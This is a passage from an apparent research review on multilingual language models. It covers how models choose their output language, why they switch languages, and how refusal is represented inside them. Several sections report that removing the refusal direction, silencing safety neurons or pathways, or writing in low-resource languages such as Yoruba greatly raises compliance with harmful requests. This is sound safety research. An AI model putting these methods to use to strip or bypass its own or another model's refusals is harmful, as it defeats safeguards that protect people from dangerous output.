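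The value of a readable trace depends on whether the model used it to reach the answer. Qi and colleagues did not test this, and they assumed without showing that readable traces help users. A developer could instead translate an English trace for the user, which would keep the accuracy of English reasoning, but a translation error might hide the mistake the user is looking for.

Supporters of reasoning in the user's language also expect it to preserve cultural knowledge and nuance. The evidence for this is weak so far. In Mofakhami and colleagues' own comparison, the twin that reasoned in English scored slightly higher in languages other than English on both tests of culturally specific questions (72.3% to 70.7% and 42.6% to 39.8%). Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues found small and inconsistent gains on cultural questions when they made models reason in the user's language.

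English traces may still be a poor model for reasoning in other languages. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measured features of mathematical reasoning traces in ten languages. Most of the features were associated with correct answers, but the strength of the association varied between languages, and in some it reversed. A reward based on the features of good English reasoning could therefore penalise good reasoning in other languages.

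### Reasoning language and refusals

An ordinary assistant's first few words largely determine whether it will refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that in a reasoning model, the decision could occur anywhere in the trace. The language of the trace might therefore affect the decision. If most safety examples were in English, an English trace could make a Yoruba request more similar to the examples the model learned from. But it could also lose the criminal sense of a Yoruba slang term.

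The available evidence is indirect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more often in English than in Chinese. But the test varied the language of the request, not the language of the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant, showed the same pattern, so the pattern can be explained without long reasoning traces.

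The self-distillation experiments described earlier hint that reasoning in English can improve safety, since models became safer by learning from a copy of themselves that reasoned in English. However, the copy also saw each request in English, which may have mattered more than the language of its reasoning.

Safe reasoning also doesn't guarantee a safe reply. *ACTR* (2026) describes models that recognise a danger in their reasoning traces but don't act on it in their final answers in another language, and argues that training on the final answer alone may not fix this. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 covered the trace as well as the answer. Building a reasoning model for other languages doesn't remove the problem either. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes the gap in refusals between English and lower-resource languages as most severe in models such as Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning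 model for English and the major Indian languages.

Qi and colleagues' method could provide a more direct test. Researchers would give a model the same harmful request in Yoruba, begin the trace in either Yoruba or English, and compare the refusals. They would also include harmless requests to detect over-refusal. They would need a different opening from "By request, I will", which already sounds like agreement and might weaken refusals in any language.

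## How a model selects its output language

Before a model writes each token, in a reasoning trace or a reply, it computes an internal state at every layer. Researchers who examined these states found that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that different languages share, and that this form is often closer to English than to any other language. Words in the language of the reply usually become the most likely output only in the last layers.

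### Reading the middle layers

To predict the next token, a model takes the vector $h$ in the residual stream after the last layer and compares it with a stored vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h}}.$$

Researchers can do the same calculation with the vector from an earlier layer. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which token the model would favour without the remaining layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues used it on three sizes of Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024).

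"Do Llamas Work in English?" tested Llama 2 models on prompts such as one that lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives the French word *fleur* and leaves the Chinese blank. The correct answer is 花 ("flower"). On such prompts, the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers gave nearly equal probability to all 32,000 tokens. In layers 41 to 70, the English answer was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese answer became more probable only in the last ten layers. The smaller models went through the same stages, and the results for German, French and Russian were similar.

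Wendler and colleagues conclude from these results that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because the model's training text was mostly English. The results could also suggest that Llama 2 translates the question into English, finds the answer and translates it back. They prefer their explanation because only a small part of each vector affected the choice of token during the English stage, which left room for other information, such as the context and the language requested. However, their tests all had one-word answers, and the logit lens can't show what the rest of the vector contains. *LinguaMap* extends the technique to longer text by rebuilding whole words at each layer before identifying their language, since many word pieces occur in several languages.

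### English or a shared code

Researchers disagree about whether to call this "thinking in English". *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) considers whether a model works in a space centred on its main training language, in a language-neutral space, or in one that depends on the input language. Based on tests with longer, open-ended text, it argues that the space is centred on English.

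*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents more evidence of a shared code, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how these features affected one another. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual were active in all three languages.

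They then replaced the features that identify the language of the text, which changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Adding features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in each of the three languages, although the features had to be added at six times their normal strength.

The features for "large" were still connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which relied more on extra features for producing words in those languages. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The example therefore shows that such a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

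*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models need English to develop a code shared between languages, by training small models on different mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The 12-layer models shared the most features between languages in their middle layers, whether English made up 90% of the text or 20%. A model trained only on the other four languages, in equal amounts, had the same pattern. But the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew.

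A shared code can therefore develop without English, but a model trained mostly on English will probably have one that leans towards English. The disagreement is partly about wording, since both sides find that English is privileged. In practice, this means that a model with a weak signal for Korean is likely to produce English.

### When the output language is settled

A model may have information about the output language long before words in that language become likely. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching to copy internal states from one translation prompt into another. They found that Llama 2 encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept it is translating.

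Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used the same method on three base models. For each sentence, they paired a translation the model did well, such as Hindi to English, with one it did badly, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied vectors from unrelated sentences.

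In Gemma 3 4B, copying a vector had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, it switched most of the translations to English. Vectors from unrelated sentences worked just as well, so the vector carried a general signal for English and not the content of the sentence. Content began to transfer one layer later. On a reading test with four possible answers, copying the vector from the matching question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left accuracy near chance.

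The table gives the layer at which each effect began.

| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific non-English language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same in all three models, though the change to English was more gradual in Llama. Switching between two languages other than English was much harder. In Gemma, it worked in at most 44% of cases between Khmer and Chinese, 12% between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. The model may still have a signal for Swedish or Russian despite these failures, because Qian and Scherrer changed only a single vector at the last token, and the rest of the prompt still specified the original language.

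### Confusion points

A confusion point is the token at which a reply switches to a language it should not be in. Marchisio and colleagues looked for these points in 15 Chinese replies from Command R, each 100 tokens long, and found nine of them in five of the replies. At each token, they measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

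Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. It averaged 1.228 at the confusion points and 0.356 elsewhere. Replies that contained a switch had about the same average entropy as those without one (0.353 and 0.365), so the higher uncertainty was confined to particular points in a reply.

Nine switches in five replies are a small sample, and some of the difference in entropy would appear even if language played no part, because a model can pick an unlikely token of any kind only where several tokens have a real chance, and entropy is high in those places. A better comparison would be with places where several Chinese words were plausible. The measurements do show how a switch can happen by chance. In one reply, the English word "called" was only the third most likely continuation but had a 22% chance of being chosen.

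### Why temperature matters

Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The model divides each token's score by the temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature increases the differences between the scores. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score.

Suppose the two leading candidates are a Chinese token and an English one, and the Chinese token's score is higher by 1. If we ignore all other tokens, the English one has a probability of 27% at $T = 1$ and 12% at $T = 0.5$. Command R also sampled only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 75%. At $T = 1$, the Chinese token has a probability of only 73%, so the English one stays in the set. At $T = 0.5$, the Chinese token has 88% and is the only token in the set, so the English one can't be sampled.

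The table gives Command R's word-level pass rates on same-language prompts, in percent.

| Language | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.6 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 95.9 |
| Hindi | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 93.8 |
| Korean | 97.0 | 97.0 | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| Russian | 96.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 87.5 |
| Chinese | 95.9 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 74.7 |
| Japanese | 96.9 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 74.5 |
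| Average | 97.2 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 86.5 |

Higher sampling temperatures caused more stray words in the wrong language, mostly above 0.7 and in Japanese and Chinese. The sampling settings had much less effect on whether whole lines were in the wrong language. When English prompts asked for another language, the line-level pass rate stayed between 64.0% and 68.2% at every setting. A lower temperature can therefore prevent stray words but does little for a model that tends to answer in English from the start.

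Beam search, which keeps several candidate replies and returns the most probable one, can make this bias worse. With ten candidates instead of one, Command R's word-level rate on same-language prompts rose from 97.8% to 99.0%, but its line-level rate on cross-language prompts fell from 74.1% to 68.4%. A likely reason for the drop is that the most probable reply was sometimes in English.

### Failed transitions in the last layers

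In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied these switches in Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English. They first tested how much depends on the first wrong token by replacing it, at each switch, with the token chosen by a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on multiple languages. The line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so correcting one token was often enough to keep the rest of the reply in the right language. The multilingual version scored 96.8%.

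They then compared the layers just before correct tokens and just before switches, in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. In both cases, English tokens were the leading candidates in the middle layers. The target language then overtook English in the last few layers if the next token was correct, but not if it was a switch. This late difference is almost inevitable, because a model about to write an English word will usually rank English words highly in its final layer. The similarity of the earlier layers is more informative, since it suggests the two cases separate late.

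Nie and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for the switch in language by measuring how much each one directly raised the probability of the token where the switch occurred. The neurons that raised it most were concentrated in the last layers. This measure probably favours late layers, because it leaves out the indirect effect an early neuron can have by changing what later layers compute.

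Turning neurons off gave stronger evidence. Nie and colleagues chose 100 neurons whose importance had fallen most after multilingual fine-tuning and set their activity to zero. The share of lines in the right language, averaged over 14 languages, rose from 35.7% to 77.8%. Turning off the 100 neurons that most often appeared important left the share at 35.8%, so the gain depended on which neurons were turned off.

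The edit had little effect on two other language tasks. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 98.4% to 98.2% on recognising sentiment. The share of correct lines reached 95.3% in Italian but only 50.0% in Japanese and 40.3% in Korean. Nie and colleagues say that the edit matches multilingual fine-tuning for most languages, but the fine-tuned model averaged about 98%. Their method also needs a fine-tuned model to identify the neurons, so it is more useful for studying the cause than for replacing such training.

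### Language vectors and features

Other researchers change a direction in the residual stream instead of individual neurons. In *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention*, Yunfan, Zou and colleagues (2025) identify a "language vector" there and report that adjusting it while the model writes reduces language confusion.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined what happens just before a model switches to Chinese. In all five models tested, a feature associated with Chinese text grew stronger over the preceding tokens and peaked at the switch. Subtracting this feature from the final layer, at the token before the switch, made switches less common, and subtracting more of it reduced them further. Subtracting a feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. *Qwen-Scope* also used these features as a training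 signal, which is one of several ways to treat language confusion through training.

Features of this kind do not capture every language signal. Qian and Scherrer found that in Gemma, copying a whole vector switched most outputs to English, but adding the features they had identified with English left the output language unchanged. This is compatible with the earlier result, because removing a Chinese feature in the final layer is a different intervention from creating a preference for English in the middle layers. Adding the features may also have failed because the available ones describe that preference poorly.

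### Masking tokens in the wrong language

A program can remove wrong-language tokens without changing the model if a token in the right language usually ranks near the top. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang and colleagues examined the points where Qwen3-8B switched language during translation. A wrong-language token ranked first 56.74% of the time, so setting the temperature to zero would not have prevented most switches. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. These percentages would fit a sample of 141 switches.

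Part of the problem lies in the lengths of the stored token vectors. A token's score is

$$u_t \cdot h = \lVert u_t \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A token can therefore score highly because its vector points in the right direction or because it is long. For example, a Chinese token with a length of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.30 scores 0.36 times the length of $h$, and beats a Hebrew token with a length of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.33.

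In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens in scripts other than Latin, Chinese and Japanese. In Gemma 3 12B, however, Chinese and Japanese tokens rarely had vectors among the longest. The imbalance in Qwen can't explain its mix-ups between English and Chinese, since both languages have many long vectors.

The gate is a small network that reads the model's final internal state and predicts which scripts may come next. It sorts tokens into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the model's leading candidates after correcting for vector length. If a token from a disallowed group could be sampled, the program masks that group by setting its probability to zero, and the model chooses from the remaining tokens.

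With the gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality stayed the same. Always choosing the top token lowered the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only to 4.2%.

A mask that allowed only Korean characters in a Korean reply would also block "Python" and "iPhone". The gate avoids many of these errors because it can allow Latin letters when the model's leading candidates include them. It allowed 86.7% of the English words that human annotators had judged appropriate in translations. On sentences whose reference translations contained Latin letters, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's replies with such letters from 46.3% to 25.9%. The corresponding share in reference translations was 38.4%, so the gate may have made the model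 too reluctant to use foreign terms.

Such blocking happens at the start of a foreign term, because the gate always allows the script of the previous token unless that token was a symbol. The same rule lets a mistaken English phrase continue once its first token gets through. The gate also can't keep English out of a Spanish reply, since both use Latin letters. It never masks scripts in the "everything else" group, such as Arabic or Thai.

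### How training could produce the switch

If changing part of a network changes the output language, that is good evidence that the part influences the choice of language in that model. It doesn't show how training gave the part that role, or that larger models work the same way. The best evidence about training comes from Qian and Scherrer's base models, which defaulted to English before any alignment training, so pretraining alone can produce the default.

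In base models, though, this default often does not determine the output language. The base version of Llama 3 70B, for example, nearly always replied to Arabic and Korean prompts in the right language, while the aligned version seldom did. If the middle layers favour English in both versions, alignment training may have weakened the last layers' shift away from English. Results from Llama 3 8B fit this explanation, since the late-layer neurons that promoted English became less important after multilingual fine-tuning. These studies did not compare the base and aligned versions of one model layer by layer, which would test the explanation directly.

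This account could also explain why examples in a few languages help a model reply in the correct language in others. If the main fault is a strong bias towards English in the last layers, examples in Italian or Russian could weaken it for Hindi as well. The neurons that cause language switches should then be largely the same across languages. If each language instead has its own set, the benefit to languages without examples must come from somewhere else in the network.

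## Whether refusal has a shared internal representation

Researchers examine a model's internal states to find out whether it failed to detect the harm in a request it answered, or detected the harm and answered anyway. Most use the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal state on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones.

### The refusal direction

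Researchers compute the direction for a language $\ell$ from the states at one layer and one token. If $\mu$ is the average state for each group of prompts, the direction is $r_\ell$ below. A prompt's score is the projection of its own state, $h(x)$, onto that direction:

$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot \frac{r_\ell}{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}.$$

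Real states have thousands of numbers, but suppose a state had only two, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be (4, 0), so only the first number would affect the score, and a prompt with the state (4, 7) would score 4.

A high score shows only that a prompt resembles the harmful group. To test whether the direction causes refusals, researchers add it to the model's internal states or remove it, and see whether the replies change. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing the direction made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

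Describing refusal as a single direction is an approximation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model can't do. But adding any of the directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of every kind, including over-refusal. This fits the statistical finding that a model's refusals largely reflect one trait.

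### One direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction computed in one language controls refusal in others. They used Google Translate to translate a set of harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, and called the result PolyRefuse. A classifier judged the models' replies after they were translated back into English. The table shows the percentage of 572 harmful requests in each of seven languages that three models complied with before any intervention.

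| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and compliance approached or passed 90% in nearly every case. Adding a direction reduced compliance, and with the English direction added, Gemma complied with no harmful requests in most languages.

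Yoruba was the exception. Removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction transfers only between "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. But adding a direction computed entirely from English prompts roughly halved compliance in Yoruba, so the mechanism behind English refusals must also work in Yoruba to some extent.

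If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues blame poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and $b$ its average distance from the other group. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

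averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

English had the highest score in all three models, as this explanation predicts. But Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen also scored higher in Yoruba than in German. Poor separation of this kind therefore can't be the main reason for the failures in Yoruba.

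Wang and colleagues also found that a model's internal states for the harmful prompts it answered lay between its states for harmless prompts and its states for the harmful prompts it refused. When they shifted the states for the answered prompts by the average difference between the two harmful groups, the model refused nearly all of those prompts. The answered prompts seem to have produced the right kind of signal, but too little of it.

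### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with after each direction was removed.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
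|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, because the model already answered most of them. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the rise in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

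$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

Removing the English direction raised compliance with Bashkir requests by 9.8 points out of a possible 12.1, so $\Delta$ is 0.81. For Tajik requests, $\Delta$ is 0.89. The English direction therefore controlled most of the little refusal in these languages. Removing the Tajik direction left compliance with Tajik requests unchanged at 92.0%, so $\Delta$ is zero.

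The Belarusian direction behaved much like the English one, with a $\Delta$ of 0.93 on English requests. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably control refusal on Bashkir and Tajik requests, but Ivanova's conclusion that they fail to do so in every language is too strong. Removing the Tajik direction gave a $\Delta$ of 0.63 on Belarusian requests and 0.30 on English ones, and removing the Bashkir direction gave 0.25 on Belarusian ones. These effects are far too large to be sampling noise, but removing a random direction would show how much of them comes from merely disturbing the model.

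The correction also magnifies noise when compliance starts high. In Tajik, a change of one percentage point in compliance moves $\Delta$ by 0.125. The Belarusian direction's $\Delta$ of 0.13 on Bashkir requests could easily be zero, since the 95% confidence interval for compliance (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the starting rate of 87.9%.

Some values were negative. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance with Bashkir requests from 87.9% to 72.2%, so that direction did not represent a tendency to refuse. The cause may be how researchers compute directions, rather than Bashkir having its own form of refusal. In English, the average state for harmful prompts includes the model's preparation to refuse them. If a model answers nearly every harmful request in Bashkir, the average contains little such preparation, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts mostly reflects their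 topics and phrasing.

The choice of layer may have contributed too. Ivanova computed all the directions at a layer that suited English. At that layer the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, but the two were more alike in later layers. Translation errors are also hardest to rule out in Bashkir, because the check relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

Adding the English direction is better evidence about these languages, since it doesn't depend on how often the model already refuses. It cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model went from answering nearly everything to refusing more than half, though Ivanova describes the effect as partial. The model could refuse in both languages but seldom did so without the added direction.

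### Harm detected without a refusal

Aziz and colleagues asked whether models detect harm in the languages where they seldom refuse. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused far fewer harmless requests, about 10% in the low-resource group.

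The pooled direction still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest values were well above chance. Yet Qwen2.5 7B, for example, refused only 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic.

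Harmful prompts can score higher than harmless ones without being refused, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a refusal seems to require a score above a certain level. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts had lower scores. The scores in this example are invented, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4.5.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts refused |
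|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Amharic | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | 1 of 5 |

In each language, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But all the Amharic scores are 4 points lower, so only one harmful Amharic prompt reaches the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the Amharic prompts perfectly, and a developer could find it from a few labelled Amharic examples without further training the model to recognize harm.

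Aziz and colleagues tested this idea with a small classifier applied to the model's internal state. They trained the classifier on high-resource languages and recalibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added the pooled direction to the internal state; otherwise, they removed it. The method thus moves prompts to the correct side of the model's own threshold without changing the threshold.

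The table shows the results for low-resource languages. Selectivity is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, unmodified | Selectivity, unmodified | Selectivity, no local examples | Selectivity, 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
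| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without any examples in the target language. Llama became less selective without them and improved only after recalibration, so the size of the shift can't always be guessed from other languages. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the four low-resource languages that have a version of it.

Two further results suggest that languages share a signal. With few examples, the pooled direction with a recalibrated threshold usually classified prompts better than a direction computed from the target language. Examples from one low-resource language also helped with others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemma's classifier averaged 0.912 when tested in the language that supplied the examples and 0.908 in other low-resource languages. Llama's averages were 0.804 and 0.628, so the signal seems to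 vary more between languages in Llama.

The refusal rates may be slightly too high. In a check of 600 replies, the judge model's labels differed from human labels on 45, and 32 of those were answers that the model had labeled as refusals. This doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on the prompts' labels.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones. A model could distinguish a request for bomb-making instructions from a request for a recipe from the word "bomb" alone, without representing the writer's intent. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this contrast makes harm look easier to detect than it is.

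The researchers trained small classifiers on internal states from English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. In the easy condition, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. The hard condition used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. One passage in the paper calls both groups safe, but the counts match XSTest's standard split. The table gives the AUC for English and five other languages.

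| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Scores for Amharic fell almost to chance in both models, while those for Arabic and Hindi fell little. Prompt length can't explain the English result, because a classifier that used only length scored 0.534 on the hard set.

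Bad translation is a more serious worry, because XSTest depends on double meanings. A literal translation of "kill a process" may sound violent in Amharic or mean nothing. To check for this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The match was nearly the same for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Bad translation is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but the check doesn't rule it out, since the same program translated in both directions and a word-for-word error can turn back into the correct English.

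The number of tokens a language needs per word explained about half of the relationship between resource level and the fall in AUC. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of token count from that of resource level. Token count alone doesn't explain the fall, because in Qwen, Hindi needs about as many tokens per word as Amharic, but its AUC fell much less.

They conclude that the representation of harm itself weakens in low-resource languages, which contradicts the title of the study by Aziz and colleagues, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The results are compatible, though, because a model may recognise that a Swahili prompt is about a dangerous subject and still be poor at judging whether the request is harmful. On PolyRefuse, recognising the subject would have been enough to refuse correctly, yet the models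 often failed to refuse. The claim that models fail to act on what they recognise therefore holds for blatant requests like those. For ambiguous requests, moving the threshold would also make the model refuse many innocent questions.

### Weak links to the English direction

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compares refusal directions in four African languages with the English one. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and then rewrote them to suit the local culture. The main measure is the share of the English direction that reappears in the other language's direction:

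$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}.$$

This would be 100% if the two directions were identical and 0% if they were at right angles. The table shows the percentages for the translated questions before cultural adaptation.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
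| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Native speakers who read the models' replies also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. Adapting the questions to the local culture changed little, and the directions before and after had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

These results do conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues. Scored on the English direction, the average harmful prompt in another language exceeds the average harmless one by

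$$\frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert} = \text{retained share} \times \lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert.$$

A negative share therefore means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The table shows a negative share for Amharic in Llama, but Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored well above harmless ones in every low-resource language. If both results are for the same prompts, layer and direction, they can hardly both be right.

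But the studies differed in their prompts, the languages they used to find the refusal direction, and their choice of layer. Aziz and colleagues mostly used blunt instructions, took the direction from ten languages pooled together, and chose the layer in each model where it affected refusal most. The African-language study used questions, took the direction from English alone, and reported its main results for layer 16 in every model. Running both sets of prompts through both procedures would show which difference matters.

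For now, the results of Aziz and colleagues deserve more weight than those of the African-language study, because Aziz and colleagues also changed the direction and observed the effect on refusals. The African-language study included no interventions, and its researchers describe their evidence as correlational. It also lacks a comparison with a well-protected language such as German, so it is unclear how much of the English direction such a language would retain. In Amharic, the models also split words into so many pieces that the internal states may be distorted before any judgement of harm.

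The study also estimated that the models had only about a 1% chance of starting a reply with a standard refusal phrase. The estimate would exclude refusals that were worded differently or written in an unexpected language, and both are likely in models that write these languages badly.

### Shared neurons and pathways

If languages share a mechanism for refusal, damaging the shared parts should weaken refusals in all of them. *Who Transfers Safety?* searched each language separately for neurons in the attention layers that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. It then deactivated the neurons that each language shared with English, which were fewer than 0.3% of the total. On translated AdvBench requests, the attack success rate outside English rose from 18.1% to 27.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Deactivating the same number of random neurons had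 almost no effect.

Deactivating the shared neurons raised the rates by 9 and 6 points, much less than the 26 and 37 points from deactivating all of a language's safety neurons, although the researchers call the two collapses comparable. Part of the difference arises because the full sets contain more neurons and the larger figures include English, but much of the refusal mechanism in these languages may lie outside the overlap with English.

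*Who Bridges Safety?* examined connections between neurons and found a larger role for the parts that languages share. It identified chains of neurons in successive layers that tended to activate together on harmful requests, or that affected one another, and called them safety pathways. The researchers then replaced the activity of each neuron in these pathways with that neuron's average on harmless prompts. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over languages other than English.

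| Model and test | Before | Random pathways | Pathways shared with English | All the language's pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 41.1 | 53.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 44.1 | 79.0 | 77.4 |

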